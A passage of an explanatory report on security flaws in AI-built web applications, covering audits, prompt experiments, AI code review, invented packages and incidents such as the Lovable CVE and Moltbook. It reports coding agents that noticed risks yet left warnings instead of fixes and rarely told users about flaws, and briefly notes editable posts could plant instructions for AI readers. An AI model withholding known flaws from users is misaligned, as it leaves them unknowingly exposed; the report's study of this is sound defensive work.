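Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The team drew its 200 at random from the 984, so the 91% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The result is weak evidence about the thousands of projects that were not online. A picture caption in *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) nevertheless applies "nine out of 10" to all 9,000 applications.

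### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

AI agents did most of the searching. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The 800 audits contained 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates because four audits covered each application. After the team merged the duplicates and removed flaws that AI had not introduced, 2,125 candidates remained.

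Another agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach the flawed code, and tried to build a harmless attack on the live site. That left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers independently checked the code and the site for each one, and counted a candidate only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, an average of 5.93 per application.

About 44% of the 2,125 candidate flaws failed the checks. If the team had accepted every candidate from its AI auditors, it would have reported 10.6 flaws per application.

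### What the audit found

The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities high or critical, using OWASP's method for rating risk. The paper doesn't give the share of applications with at least one severe flaw, which would be more useful to users.

Broken access control was the most common category, affecting 64% of applications. Injection affected 54%, and authentication failures, where an application doesn't properly check who a visitor is, affected 51.5%. One health-care provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information. The team also found a command injection flaw that would have given an outsider full control of a server.

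| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest applications had almost six times as many flaws as the smallest but only about a quarter of the density. Much of the extra code may have no bearing on security, or the auditors may have missed more flaws in the applications that took longest to read, so the lower density doesn't show that AI writes safer code in large projects.

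### Clean applications and clustered flaws

Eighteen applications had no confirmed flaw, far more than expected if flaws occurred independently. If each application had many places where a flaw could occur, with a small, equal and independent chance at each, the share with none would be about e^−m, where m is the average number of flaws per application. With m = 5.93, that share is 0.27%, or about half an application in 200.

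Differences in size explain only a little of this. Applying the same formula separately to each row of the table gives an expected total of about three clean applications, nearly two of them among the 15 smallest. The 15 or so clean applications beyond those three suggest that applications of similar length differ widely in how likely they are to have flaws. For example, a site with no accounts and no stored data has little for an attacker to exploit, while an agent may copy one vulnerable pattern across a whole application.

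### How the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the code, its surrounding comments and its change history to find out how each vulnerability arose. They sorted the causes into eight kinds, which they grouped into three classes. In knowledge defects, the agent or the user missed a security requirement. In objective defects, getting something to work took priority over security. In memory defects, the agent lost track of a security task. The table describes the eight kinds in plainer words than the paper's. The severity figure for invented functions is calculated from the paper's totals.

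| Class | Kind of failure | Flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Security rule that nobody stated | 658 | 58% |
| Knowledge | Security step left to the user | 72 | 67% |
| Knowledge | Invented function or fact | 13 | 62% |
| Knowledge | Unsafe instruction | 9 | 100% |
| Objective | Design meant for a demonstration | 174 | 79% |
| Objective | Repair that weakened security | 100 | 77% |
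| Memory | Protection added in some places only | 110 | 66% |
| Memory | Unfinished task forgotten | 50 | 90% |

Unstated rules account for more than half of the flaws. Suppose a shop owner asks for a page where customers can see their invoices, and the agent writes this:

```
app.get("/invoices/:number", requireLogin, (req, res) => {
  res.send(findInvoice(req.params.number))
})
```

The code checks that the visitor has logged in, then sends whichever invoice the web address specifies. It never checks whose invoice it is. The owner didn't mention that customers mustn't see each other's invoices, and she won't notice the problem when she tests the page with her own account.

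The other knowledge defects are rarer. One application saved copies of its database in the project folder and relied on the owner to keep them private. The owner published them on GitHub, exposing users' email addresses and scrambled passwords. Another application called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling let it continue without encrypting anything. In a third, the agent followed written instructions to protect a secret access key by shifting each character one or two places, which is easy to reverse.

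One of the objective defects was in an application that kept access tokens in the visitor's browser in an encoding that anyone can reverse. The code included a comment that this was for a demonstration. Another defect was in an application whose normal login produced an error. The fix was to add a second login with a username and password written into the code.

Memory defects are sometimes visible in the code itself. One live application had a login function much like this simplified version:

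```
function signIn(email, password) {
  const user = findUser(email)
  // TODO: check the password once accounts have one
  startSession(user)
}
```

Nobody returned to the task, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. In another application, the agent wrote a check for access keys and applied it to a new group of addresses but left 11 older addresses open.

The counts for each kind depend on what evidence remains in the project. A forgotten task leaves a comment, but an unsafe request typed into a chat window usually leaves nothing. The resulting flaw would probably be classified as an unstated rule, so nine is a minimum for unsafe instructions and 658 may be too high for unstated rules.

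Human programmers also forget tasks and write temporary code. Deng, Fan and Meng argue that ordinary development teams catch many of these mistakes through code review and checks before release, but that an application built in a week is unlikely to get either. When the researchers had a newer model redo 70 of the tasks, the same flaw returned in about a quarter of the attempts.

### How far to trust the 91%

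False alarms are unlikely to have raised the rate much, because an application with several confirmed flaws is still vulnerable if all but one turn out to be harmless. About three quarters of the vulnerable applications had three or more flaws, so even if two flaws in every application were false alarms, roughly two thirds of the 200 applications would remain vulnerable. A stricter definition of a vulnerability could lower the rate somewhat, because some of the 64 logging flaws probably just make an attack harder to notice.

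The audit's miss rate is harder to measure. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the AI auditors' reports and found nothing the auditors had missed. The paper concludes that the miss rate is below 15%, using the rule of three: if something never happens in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 15% for 20 projects. This limit applies to the share of projects in which the outside researchers would find a flaw the auditors missed, not to the share of all flaws missed. It also leaves out any flaw that both the researchers and the AI overlooked.

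The AI auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application that OWASP makes for security training. But Juice Shop is famous, and the models' training data probably described many of its flaws. Manual testing can find flaws that automatic methods miss. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, used both on 12 generated web applications, and only the manual testing found the most severe flaw.

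Claude Code also audited applications that Claude Code had written. If a model misses the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it, the audit would undercount flaws. Copilot ran on an OpenAI model, which reduces this risk. Missed flaws could only raise the 91% figure, and only if they were in the 18 applications where the audit found none.

The larger uncertainty is which other applications the rate applies to. All 200 audited applications were open-source projects on GitHub, whereas a business usually keeps its code private. People who publish their code may be hobbyists with little at stake, or they may be more experienced than the average Lovable user, so it is unclear whether the sample makes the rate too high or too low. The filters select for size and documentation but don't measure whether anyone uses the application. However, the results were similar for the Claude Code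 and Lovable projects, so the findings don't depend on one tool.

The audit had no control group of human-built applications, so the paper lists OWASP's figures beside its own. For broken access control, the audit's rate is 64% and OWASP's is 3.74%. The researchers warn that the two rates come from different applications and methods, so the gap isn't a measured difference. Injection and authentication failures rank second and third in the audit but fifth and eighth in OWASP's figures, and the researchers still take this as a sign that vibe coding neglects these areas.

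Like the percentages, the category rankings could change with the audit method even if the applications were identical, since an agent that reads the source code can detect, for example, that a login function never checks the password.

### Scanning from outside

Security companies have scanned many more AI-built sites than the 200 in the audit, but without access to the source code. Many of their findings concern Supabase, a hosted database service that applications built with Lovable often use. The visitor's browser requests records directly from the database, using a key in the page's code that Supabase intends to be public. Row-level security, a set of database rules about which rows each user may read or change, protects the data. If the rules are missing or too loose, a stranger can use the key to request the whole customer table.

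Escape, a company that sells security scanners, describes in its *Methodology* how it scanned about 5,600 web applications for security problems. It found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. About 4,000 of the applications came from Lovable's directory of launched projects. Escape found the rest through other platforms' sites, Reddit and Shodan, a search engine for devices and servers connected to the internet. It left out sites that were recognisably about health or education.

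Escape's methodology page doesn't give the share of applications with a vulnerability, and the totals aren't enough to calculate it. The share would be about 36% if each of the 2,000 vulnerabilities were in a different application, but much lower if they were clustered, as in the audit of 200. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* repeats the count of 2,000 but puts the number of applications at 1,400, which makes the vulnerabilities look four times as common.

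Escape's count is about 0.36 vulnerabilities per application, a sixteenth of the 5.93 in the audit. Much of the gap must come from differences in method. Escape's scanner avoided anything that could disrupt a site, so it didn't send injection attacks. Injection affected more than half of the audited applications. Escape also kept only findings it could confirm with high confidence, and calls its results a lower bound.

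Escape confirmed missing access checks by repeating requests without a login token and seeing whether the data still came back. This shows that a stranger can read the data but not whether the owner meant it to be public, though owners almost certainly did not mean to publish bank account numbers. Escape had a commercial interest in alarming results. It later raised $18 million, and according to The Next Web's *Escape raises $18M to replace pen-testers with AI agents*, the research made the pitch to investors "almost write itself".

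### One scan with four possible rates

In a later scan, *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), Symbiotic Security used search engines, web archives and other public records to find AI-built sites that use Supabase. The table gives four rates from the same 1,072 sites, which show how much the rate can depend on what is counted.

| What counts as a vulnerability | Sites | Rate |
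|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 1,046 | 98% |
| A high or critical finding | 313 | 29% |
| A critical finding | 173 | 16% |
| A database table that anyone can read | 39 | 4% |

The 98% mostly reflects missing headers, which are instructions to the browser on how to treat a page. All 1,046 sites lacked the header that limits which features, such as the camera, a page may use, and nearly all lacked two others. Symbiotic Security rates these findings as low or medium severity, and a missing header doesn't by itself let anyone read or change the site's data.

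The 29% figure is not much more reliable. Of the 313 sites with a high or critical finding, 308 had their public Supabase key marked as a high-severity exposure, although the company explains in the same post that this key is public by design.

About 80% of the critical findings are that strangers could change or delete records. But the company says its scanner modified nothing and only checked whether the database responded. A Supabase database can accept a delete request but delete nothing, because its rules hide every row from the requester. Some of the 172 sites that supposedly allowed deletion may therefore have been safe.

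The 39 sites with readable tables are the clearest cases of exposure, though some of the tables held votes or site settings, which an owner might reasonably make public. Others held payments, private messages or administrators' accounts.

### Exposed by mistake or on purpose

Some applications are open to everyone because the owner never set up a login, or set up one that gives no protection. The security company Wiz found Lovable applications that checked passwords in the visitor's browser. Anyone could read the correct password in the page's code, or skip the login by changing one value stored in the browser. The other common problems Wiz describes are secret keys in the page's code, database rules that allow too much access, and internal tools published without a login.

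Wiz's main finding is that one in five organisations were exposed to such risks. This figure counts organisations, each of which may have built one application or hundreds. Wiz doesn't explain which organisations it counted or how many there were, and one sentence in its post could also mean only that one in five organisations use these platforms. *Wiz* (2026), a blog post by another company, Hyrax, gives the figure as "1 in 5 Vibe-Coded Apps", a rate that Wiz never reported.

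Wiz found internal tools by searching for Lovable's web domain and other identifying text. It says many were never meant to be public, but doesn't explain how it knew.

The Israeli security company Red Access ran the largest search, and accounts of its results differ. The company's article for The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 380,000 publicly accessible "web assets" on vibe-coding platforms. Roughly 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that all 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, says the 5,000 had virtually no security and about 40% of them exposed sensitive data.

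By Red Access's count, the sensitive cases make up 40% of the corporate-looking applications, or about 0.5% of all the assets. Neither figure is a vulnerability rate for AI-built software. Red Access found the applications by searching Google and Bing for the platforms' domains, according to a summary of WIRED's report on the news site index.vn. That search would have missed most applications behind a proper login, so the 40% describes an unusually open group. The 0.5% would be right only if none of the other 375,000 assets held sensitive data, and Red Access doesn't report checking them all.

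The researchers and the platforms also disagree about whether the owners meant to publish. The researchers told Axios that some of the platforms made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive replied that it is "expected behavior" for a public application to be accessible. Base44, another platform, objected that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the applications had made them public deliberately.

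Axios verified several of the exposures itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Some of the applications it viewed went offline within days, after the companies learned of the problem, which suggests at least those owners had not wanted them public.

Many of these exposures may be unrelated to the quality of the AI's code. If an employee builds a sales tracker and leaves it on the public setting, strangers can read the figures even if the code has no flaws, as they could with a spreadsheet shared by an open link. The platforms make this mistake easier because they let someone with no training connect company data and publish the app in an afternoon.

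## How prompts, models and existing code change the rate

Unlike an audit of finished applications, an experiment can show whether a different prompt or a stronger model would have prevented a flaw, because researchers give an AI the same task repeatedly and change one condition at a time.

### Repeating the tasks that went wrong

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* followed up on 70 of the vulnerabilities confirmed in its audit. The researchers chose them at random from the cases they could recreate, covering seven of the eight kinds of failure. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked a coding agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw returned.

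In the baseline setting, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-strength OpenAI model, and received a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven settings changed one thing. Every task was run three times in each setting, for a total of 1,680 runs.

| Setting | Runs with the flaw (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
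| Agent has a security add-on | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, although the phrase doesn't mention security. It helped most with security rules that nobody had stated, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. The security add-on, a set of written instructions for the agent, worked about as well. Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs than the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance.

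The detailed technical request made the software much less secure. Deng, Fan and Meng think the agent followed the instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. The details may also have led it back towards the original, flawed design. People who paste in technical instructions they don't understand could therefore end up with less secure software than if they had asked in plain words.

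Using a stronger model lowered the rate only up to a point. It fell from 39.5% with Luna to 25.7% with Terra, but Sol, the strongest of the three, did no better than Terra. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) also found no steady improvement across four Claude models writing Python programs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest scanner findings per program (0.82), but Sonnet 5 had more than the older Sonnet 4.6 (1.44 compared with 1.09).

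As in LSCBench, every replay task came from a place where a flaw had already occurred, and the researchers checked only for that flaw, so the replay percentages are not general vulnerability rates.

The baseline also does not show that Terra is four times safer than the AI that wrote the original code, because agents' results vary from run to run. Of the 560 combinations of task and setting, 22% gave mixed results in three identical runs. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one attempt out of four, the task can enter the sample only if the original attempt went wrong, but the same agent would repeat the mistake only a quarter of the time. The comparisons between settings avoid this problem because every setting used the same 70 tasks.

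### Asking for security explicitly

Andročec tested a much fuller request. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote his 12 web applications in six pairs. In each pair, one prompt only described what to build, and the other added a page of general security requirements to the same description, such as using parameterised queries and checking each user's access to each record.

He confirmed 51 flaws in the six applications built without the requirements and 24 in the six built with them. All 13 flaws he rated high or critical were in the first six. The model built each application only once, so part of the difference could be luck, but in every pair the application built with the requirements had fewer flaws. The test probably favoured the requirements somewhat, because he based both the requirements and the design of the applications on the OWASP Top 10.

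When Sun and colleagues added "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities" to requests for new web applications, all three agents they tested wrote clearly more secure code. But hints about vulnerabilities made little difference in SusVibes, where agents add features to large existing projects. A reminder may be enough when the model can already apply a standard fix, such as a parameterised query, but less useful when the flaw depends on how a particular project works.

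### Copying from existing code

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich mainly studied whether flaws in existing code lead agents to write similar ones. They kept the agent's task the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

In one web experiment, agents wrote a new application in a folder that already held up to five finished ones, either all secure or all insecure versions. The new application didn't depend on the finished ones, so the agents had no need to open them. There were 96 tasks, made from 24 scenarios in four web frameworks, and the agents also did every task with no finished applications in the folder. Compared with that baseline, insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were both secure and correct by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

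The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred, described what the code should do, and had the agent write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and unsafe in the other. The researchers then ran an attack known to trigger the original error.

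One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent had to write code that adds a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. A file for another type of card contained similar code, which checked the length of the path in one version and not in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file had it.

The share of secure solutions, averaged over five agents, was 35.4 percentage points lower in the projects with unsafe code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell the most, from 91% to 42%, and every agent's fell by at least 25 points.

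The two averages don't measure the same thing. The 3.4-point figure for web applications compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the 35.4-point figure for C/C++ compares unsafe code with safe code. The equivalent gap for web applications is 7.8 points. The design of the experiments probably explains the rest of the difference. In the C/C++ experiment, the agents had to read the surrounding code to do their task, and the researchers had deliberately chosen places with similar code to copy. A web application had to withstand every attack in the test, so copying one more flaw couldn't lower the rate any further if the application was already vulnerable in some other way.

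The rate changed little when neighbouring applications had flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, so the agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

Telling agents to follow the project's existing style strengthened the effect of existing code. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in the C and C++ projects grew from 49 to 55 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects, but in the web experiment agents given this warning gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. With the one-sentence security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the projects with safe code, but 68% of the time in those with unsafe code.

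In a vibe-coded application, the agent mostly copies code it wrote itself. If the first page it builds doesn't check who owns an invoice, later pages may not check either. But Sun and colleagues tested only one addition at a time, so we don't know how far flaws multiply over months of work. Their results also suggest that fixing a flaw early can make later code safer, because the agent then has a safe example to copy.

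### Flaws that agents recognise but don't fix

In 90 of the 434 replay runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly noted the risk, but often wrote a warning or a comment instead of secure code. Agents probably detected the risk in a larger share of these runs, because the count includes only risks they put into words.

When an agent had written vulnerable C or C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked it to review the code and say whether it contained any bugs. Three agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%. Unless someone asked, the agents rarely told the user about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it at the end of its work in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

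The agents probably weren't looking for flaws while they wrote. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the answers, the agent said it had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but these answers fit the experiment's finding that changing the other code changed the result.

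The 69.9% figure may overstate how well the agents review code. The researchers asked for a review only when the code was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents would wrongly flag safe code.

It also seems to conflict with the replay, where "review your changes" barely helped. But that instruction was part of the original request and didn't mention bugs, and it counted as helping only if the finished code was free of the flaw. Sun and colleagues asked about bugs after the agent had finished, and didn't require it to fix anything. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot fixed some common flaws after a follow-up request but missed others completely.

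### Review as a separate step

If agents find more flaws when reviewing code than when writing it, a separate review should make their code safer. Surikov tested this with 26 Python tasks, repeating each one ten times per model and set-up. After a Claude model wrote a program, a separate session of the same model reviewed it, and the first session then used the review to rewrite the program. Scanner findings fell by 42%, from 1.34 per program to 0.78.

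The reduction was 57% when the rewriting model also received two scanners' findings on its first version. However, the same two scanners were then used to measure the result, so some of the extra improvement may come from code rewritten to avoid triggering them. Surikov didn't test whether the programs still worked.

Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of rewrites also introduced a type of finding that the original program didn't have. Repeating the process may not help. Andročec cites a 2025 experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed in which five rounds of AI refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%. Someone who asks an AI to fix its code should therefore have the new version checked too.

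*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real flaws AI reviewers find. The study used 265 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Every flaw had got past the projects' own checks. The AI reviewer saw the change and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw, and had to explain its actual cause. Another AI model judged the explanations.

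| Reviewer | Flaws found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences between the top four models are not statistically significant. But GPT-6 Sol clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, finding 58 flaws that the older model missed, while the older model found only four that GPT-6 Sol missed. Models may therefore be improving faster at reviewing code than at writing it securely, since Veracode's pass rates for generated code hardly changed in a year. Some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data, though the researchers found no clear sign that this raised the scores.

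In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program had already released. All eight reviewers commented on the file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A developer who acted on either explanation might leave the vulnerability in place.

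Specialised security tools don't always help. The share of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found was 8.3 points lower in OpenAI's Codex Security than in the ordinary Codex application, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's result by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost.

The reviewers found nearly three quarters of the memory errors on average, but only about half of the logic errors. The lower rate for logic errors matters for AI-built web applications, where the most common flaw is a missing access check and memory errors are rare.

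Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used flaws closer to those in web applications. They tested three models on vulnerabilities that their employer, Airbnb, had confirmed and fixed in its own code. The models reviewed the 40 pull requests that had introduced the flaws. GPT-5.5 found 21, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13 and Claude Opus 4.7 found seven. On 12 of the 40, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no problems. The instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm may have lowered all three results.

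In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the same code, which let anyone carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. Sonnet 4.6 called the code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out what an attacker could do with it.

Models did better when Airbnb's researchers had them search existing code for 49 flaws. Sonnet 4.6 found 71%, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus 4.7 found 37%. However, they had help from a starting list of files that apparently came from the later fixes. All three are older than the best models in the test by Yang and colleagues.

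Neither team measured false alarms. A reviewer that finds three quarters of the flaws is much less useful if it also reports ten false ones for each real one, especially to someone who can't read the code to check.

People who use app-building platforms depend largely on the platforms' built-in checks. Replit automatically scans the packages (ready-made code written by other people) that an application uses, but only paying customers can have an AI agent run a security scan, and they still have to decide which findings the agent should fix. A package scan alone would have missed all 75 flaws in Andročec's applications, because none came from a package.

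OX Security's *Are AI App Builders Secure?* reports that Lovable, Base44 and Bolt all failed a basic security test, and that their built-in detection was inconsistent, incomplete or missing. This evidence is weak because it comes from a security company and covers only one simple application per platform. No one seems to have independently measured what share of flaws any platform's scanner catches.

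### Invented packages

A model creates another risk when it names a package that doesn't exist. Developers usually download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's instructions. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

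Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of mentioned packages that didn't exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented package name. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that the share of nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models may have caught up with commercial ones.

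Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because Churilov had counted some correct package references as inventions. Python code can refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`. Churilov corrected these errors and checked every remaining name against the live registries in November 2026.

All five models invented 104 package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested the names of at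 least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it.

If 3% of answers contain an invented package name and strangers later register 1% of those names, about three answers in 10,000 would point to a stranger's package. This is a rough estimate, because models invent some names far more often than others and attackers would register the common ones.

A coding agent may avoid many of these mistakes, since installing a package that doesn't exist produces an error, and the agent can then look for the right one. But once an attacker has registered the name, the package installs without an error. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. A tool that checks only whether a package exists would let all of these through. Some of the prompts deliberately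 baited the models, so ordinary requests would produce fewer such names.

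## Data exposures and recorded vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Outsiders have found serious flaws in AI-built applications that people were already using. These cases show what such flaws can do in practice, but news reports sometimes blame AI coding with little evidence. To judge a case, we need to know whether AI wrote the code, whether that code caused the exposure, whether anyone took data or could have, and what the owner fixed.

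### Row-level security

Several of the best-documented cases resulted from missing or faulty row-level security, the database rules that set who may read or change each row. For example, an application might keep all its invoices in one table, with a customer number on each row. In a traditional web application, the browser sends a request to a program on the server, which decides which rows to fetch. In Lovable applications that use Supabase, the browser queries the database directly and visitors can edit the query, so the database has to block access to other customers' rows.

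A rule that does this, adapted from an example in Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, looks like this:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "own_invoices" ON invoices
  FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on row-level security, which stops visitors from reading any rows unless a policy allows it. The policy lets a visitor read a row only if its customer number matches the account she is logged in to. If customer 17 edits the query to ask for every invoice, she still gets only her own, and a visitor who hasn't logged in gets none. Without the first line, the same query returns every customer's invoices to anyone who sends it.

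As with other missing access checks, the owner's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the page requests only the current customer's invoices.

A table can also have a policy and still be open. If the condition in brackets were `true`, everyone could read every row. Reading and writing need separate rules too. On a public forum, for example, everyone should be able to read a post, but only its author should edit it.

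### CVE-2025-48757 and the Lovable sites

Linkable is a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Matt Palmer edited one of his browser's requests to the site on 20 March 2025 and received its whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable.

He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Whenever a page requested data from an outside service, the script changed the request to one for all the data. It found 303 addresses with inadequate row-level security, spread over 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

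The 10.3% could understate the vulnerability rate, because the script never logged in or went beyond the home page. It could also overstate the rate, because some of the tables may have held nothing private, and Palmer doesn't say how many held private data.

Lovable's AI wrote these sites, but who caused the flaw is disputed. In their first email to Lovable, Palmer and Low guessed that many users didn't understand row-level security, and that Lovable's code sent insecure requests whenever those users connected a database without setting it up properly. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the formal disclosure, attributes the flaw to default rules that don't match what an application is meant to allow.

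The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed" and includes Lovable's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That argument is about who should have prevented the flaw, and doesn't contradict the finding that strangers could read the tables. The argument is also weak for customers who can't program, since they are unlikely to know that the rules exist. Palmer's employer had an interest in embarrassing Lovable, but an engineer at the software company Palantir found the same flaw independently.

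That engineer extracted people's debts, home addresses and secret keys, then posted about the flaw on 14 April 2025. Palmer's disclosure cites the post as evidence that someone was actively exploiting the flaw. The engineer's extraction was a public demonstration rather than a theft, and it is unknown whether anyone else quietly copied data.

Lovable added a security scan on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any policy, so a table whose policy had the condition `true` would have passed. He tested Linkable again a month later. The rules now worked for requests from logged-in users, but when he deleted the part of the request that identified him, the site gave him full access. He could also add records, including one that marked his own order as paid.

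INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. In April, the finders had rated it as letting outsiders read data but not change it, which works out to a score of 8.6. Adding a limited ability to change data raises the score to 9.3.

This one CVE covers at least 170 vulnerable sites, so CVE counts can understate the number of vulnerable applications.

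### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post and comment. It became famous within days in January 2026, and its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz researchers, browsing the site like ordinary visitors, found its public Supabase key in the page's code within minutes. Moltbook had no row-level security, so the key gave access to the whole database.

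Anyone could read roughly 4.75 million records. They included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and login tokens that would have let a stranger take over the accounts of 1.5 million agents. Some of the private messages contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys that agents had shared with each other. Far fewer than 1.5 million people were affected, because only about 17,000 people owned the agents.

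Strangers could also edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Many of Moltbook's readers are AI agents that may act on what they read, so an attacker could have planted instructions for them in a popular post.

The repair took several attempts:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that strangers can read the table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures three tables |
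| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages and three other tables |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all tables |

The full repair was quick, taking just under three hours. But after the first fix, strangers could still read the private messages, and an owner working alone might have thought the problem was solved.

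The founder himself said that AI wrote the code, and his statement is fairly strong evidence because he was boasting rather than making excuses. Wiz traces the exposure to a single Supabase setting but doesn't establish whether the AI chose that setting or the founder overlooked it. An owner who leaves all the code to an AI, though, probably leaves most of the set-up to it too.

Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so others may also have found it without reporting it.

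### An education application with its login check reversed

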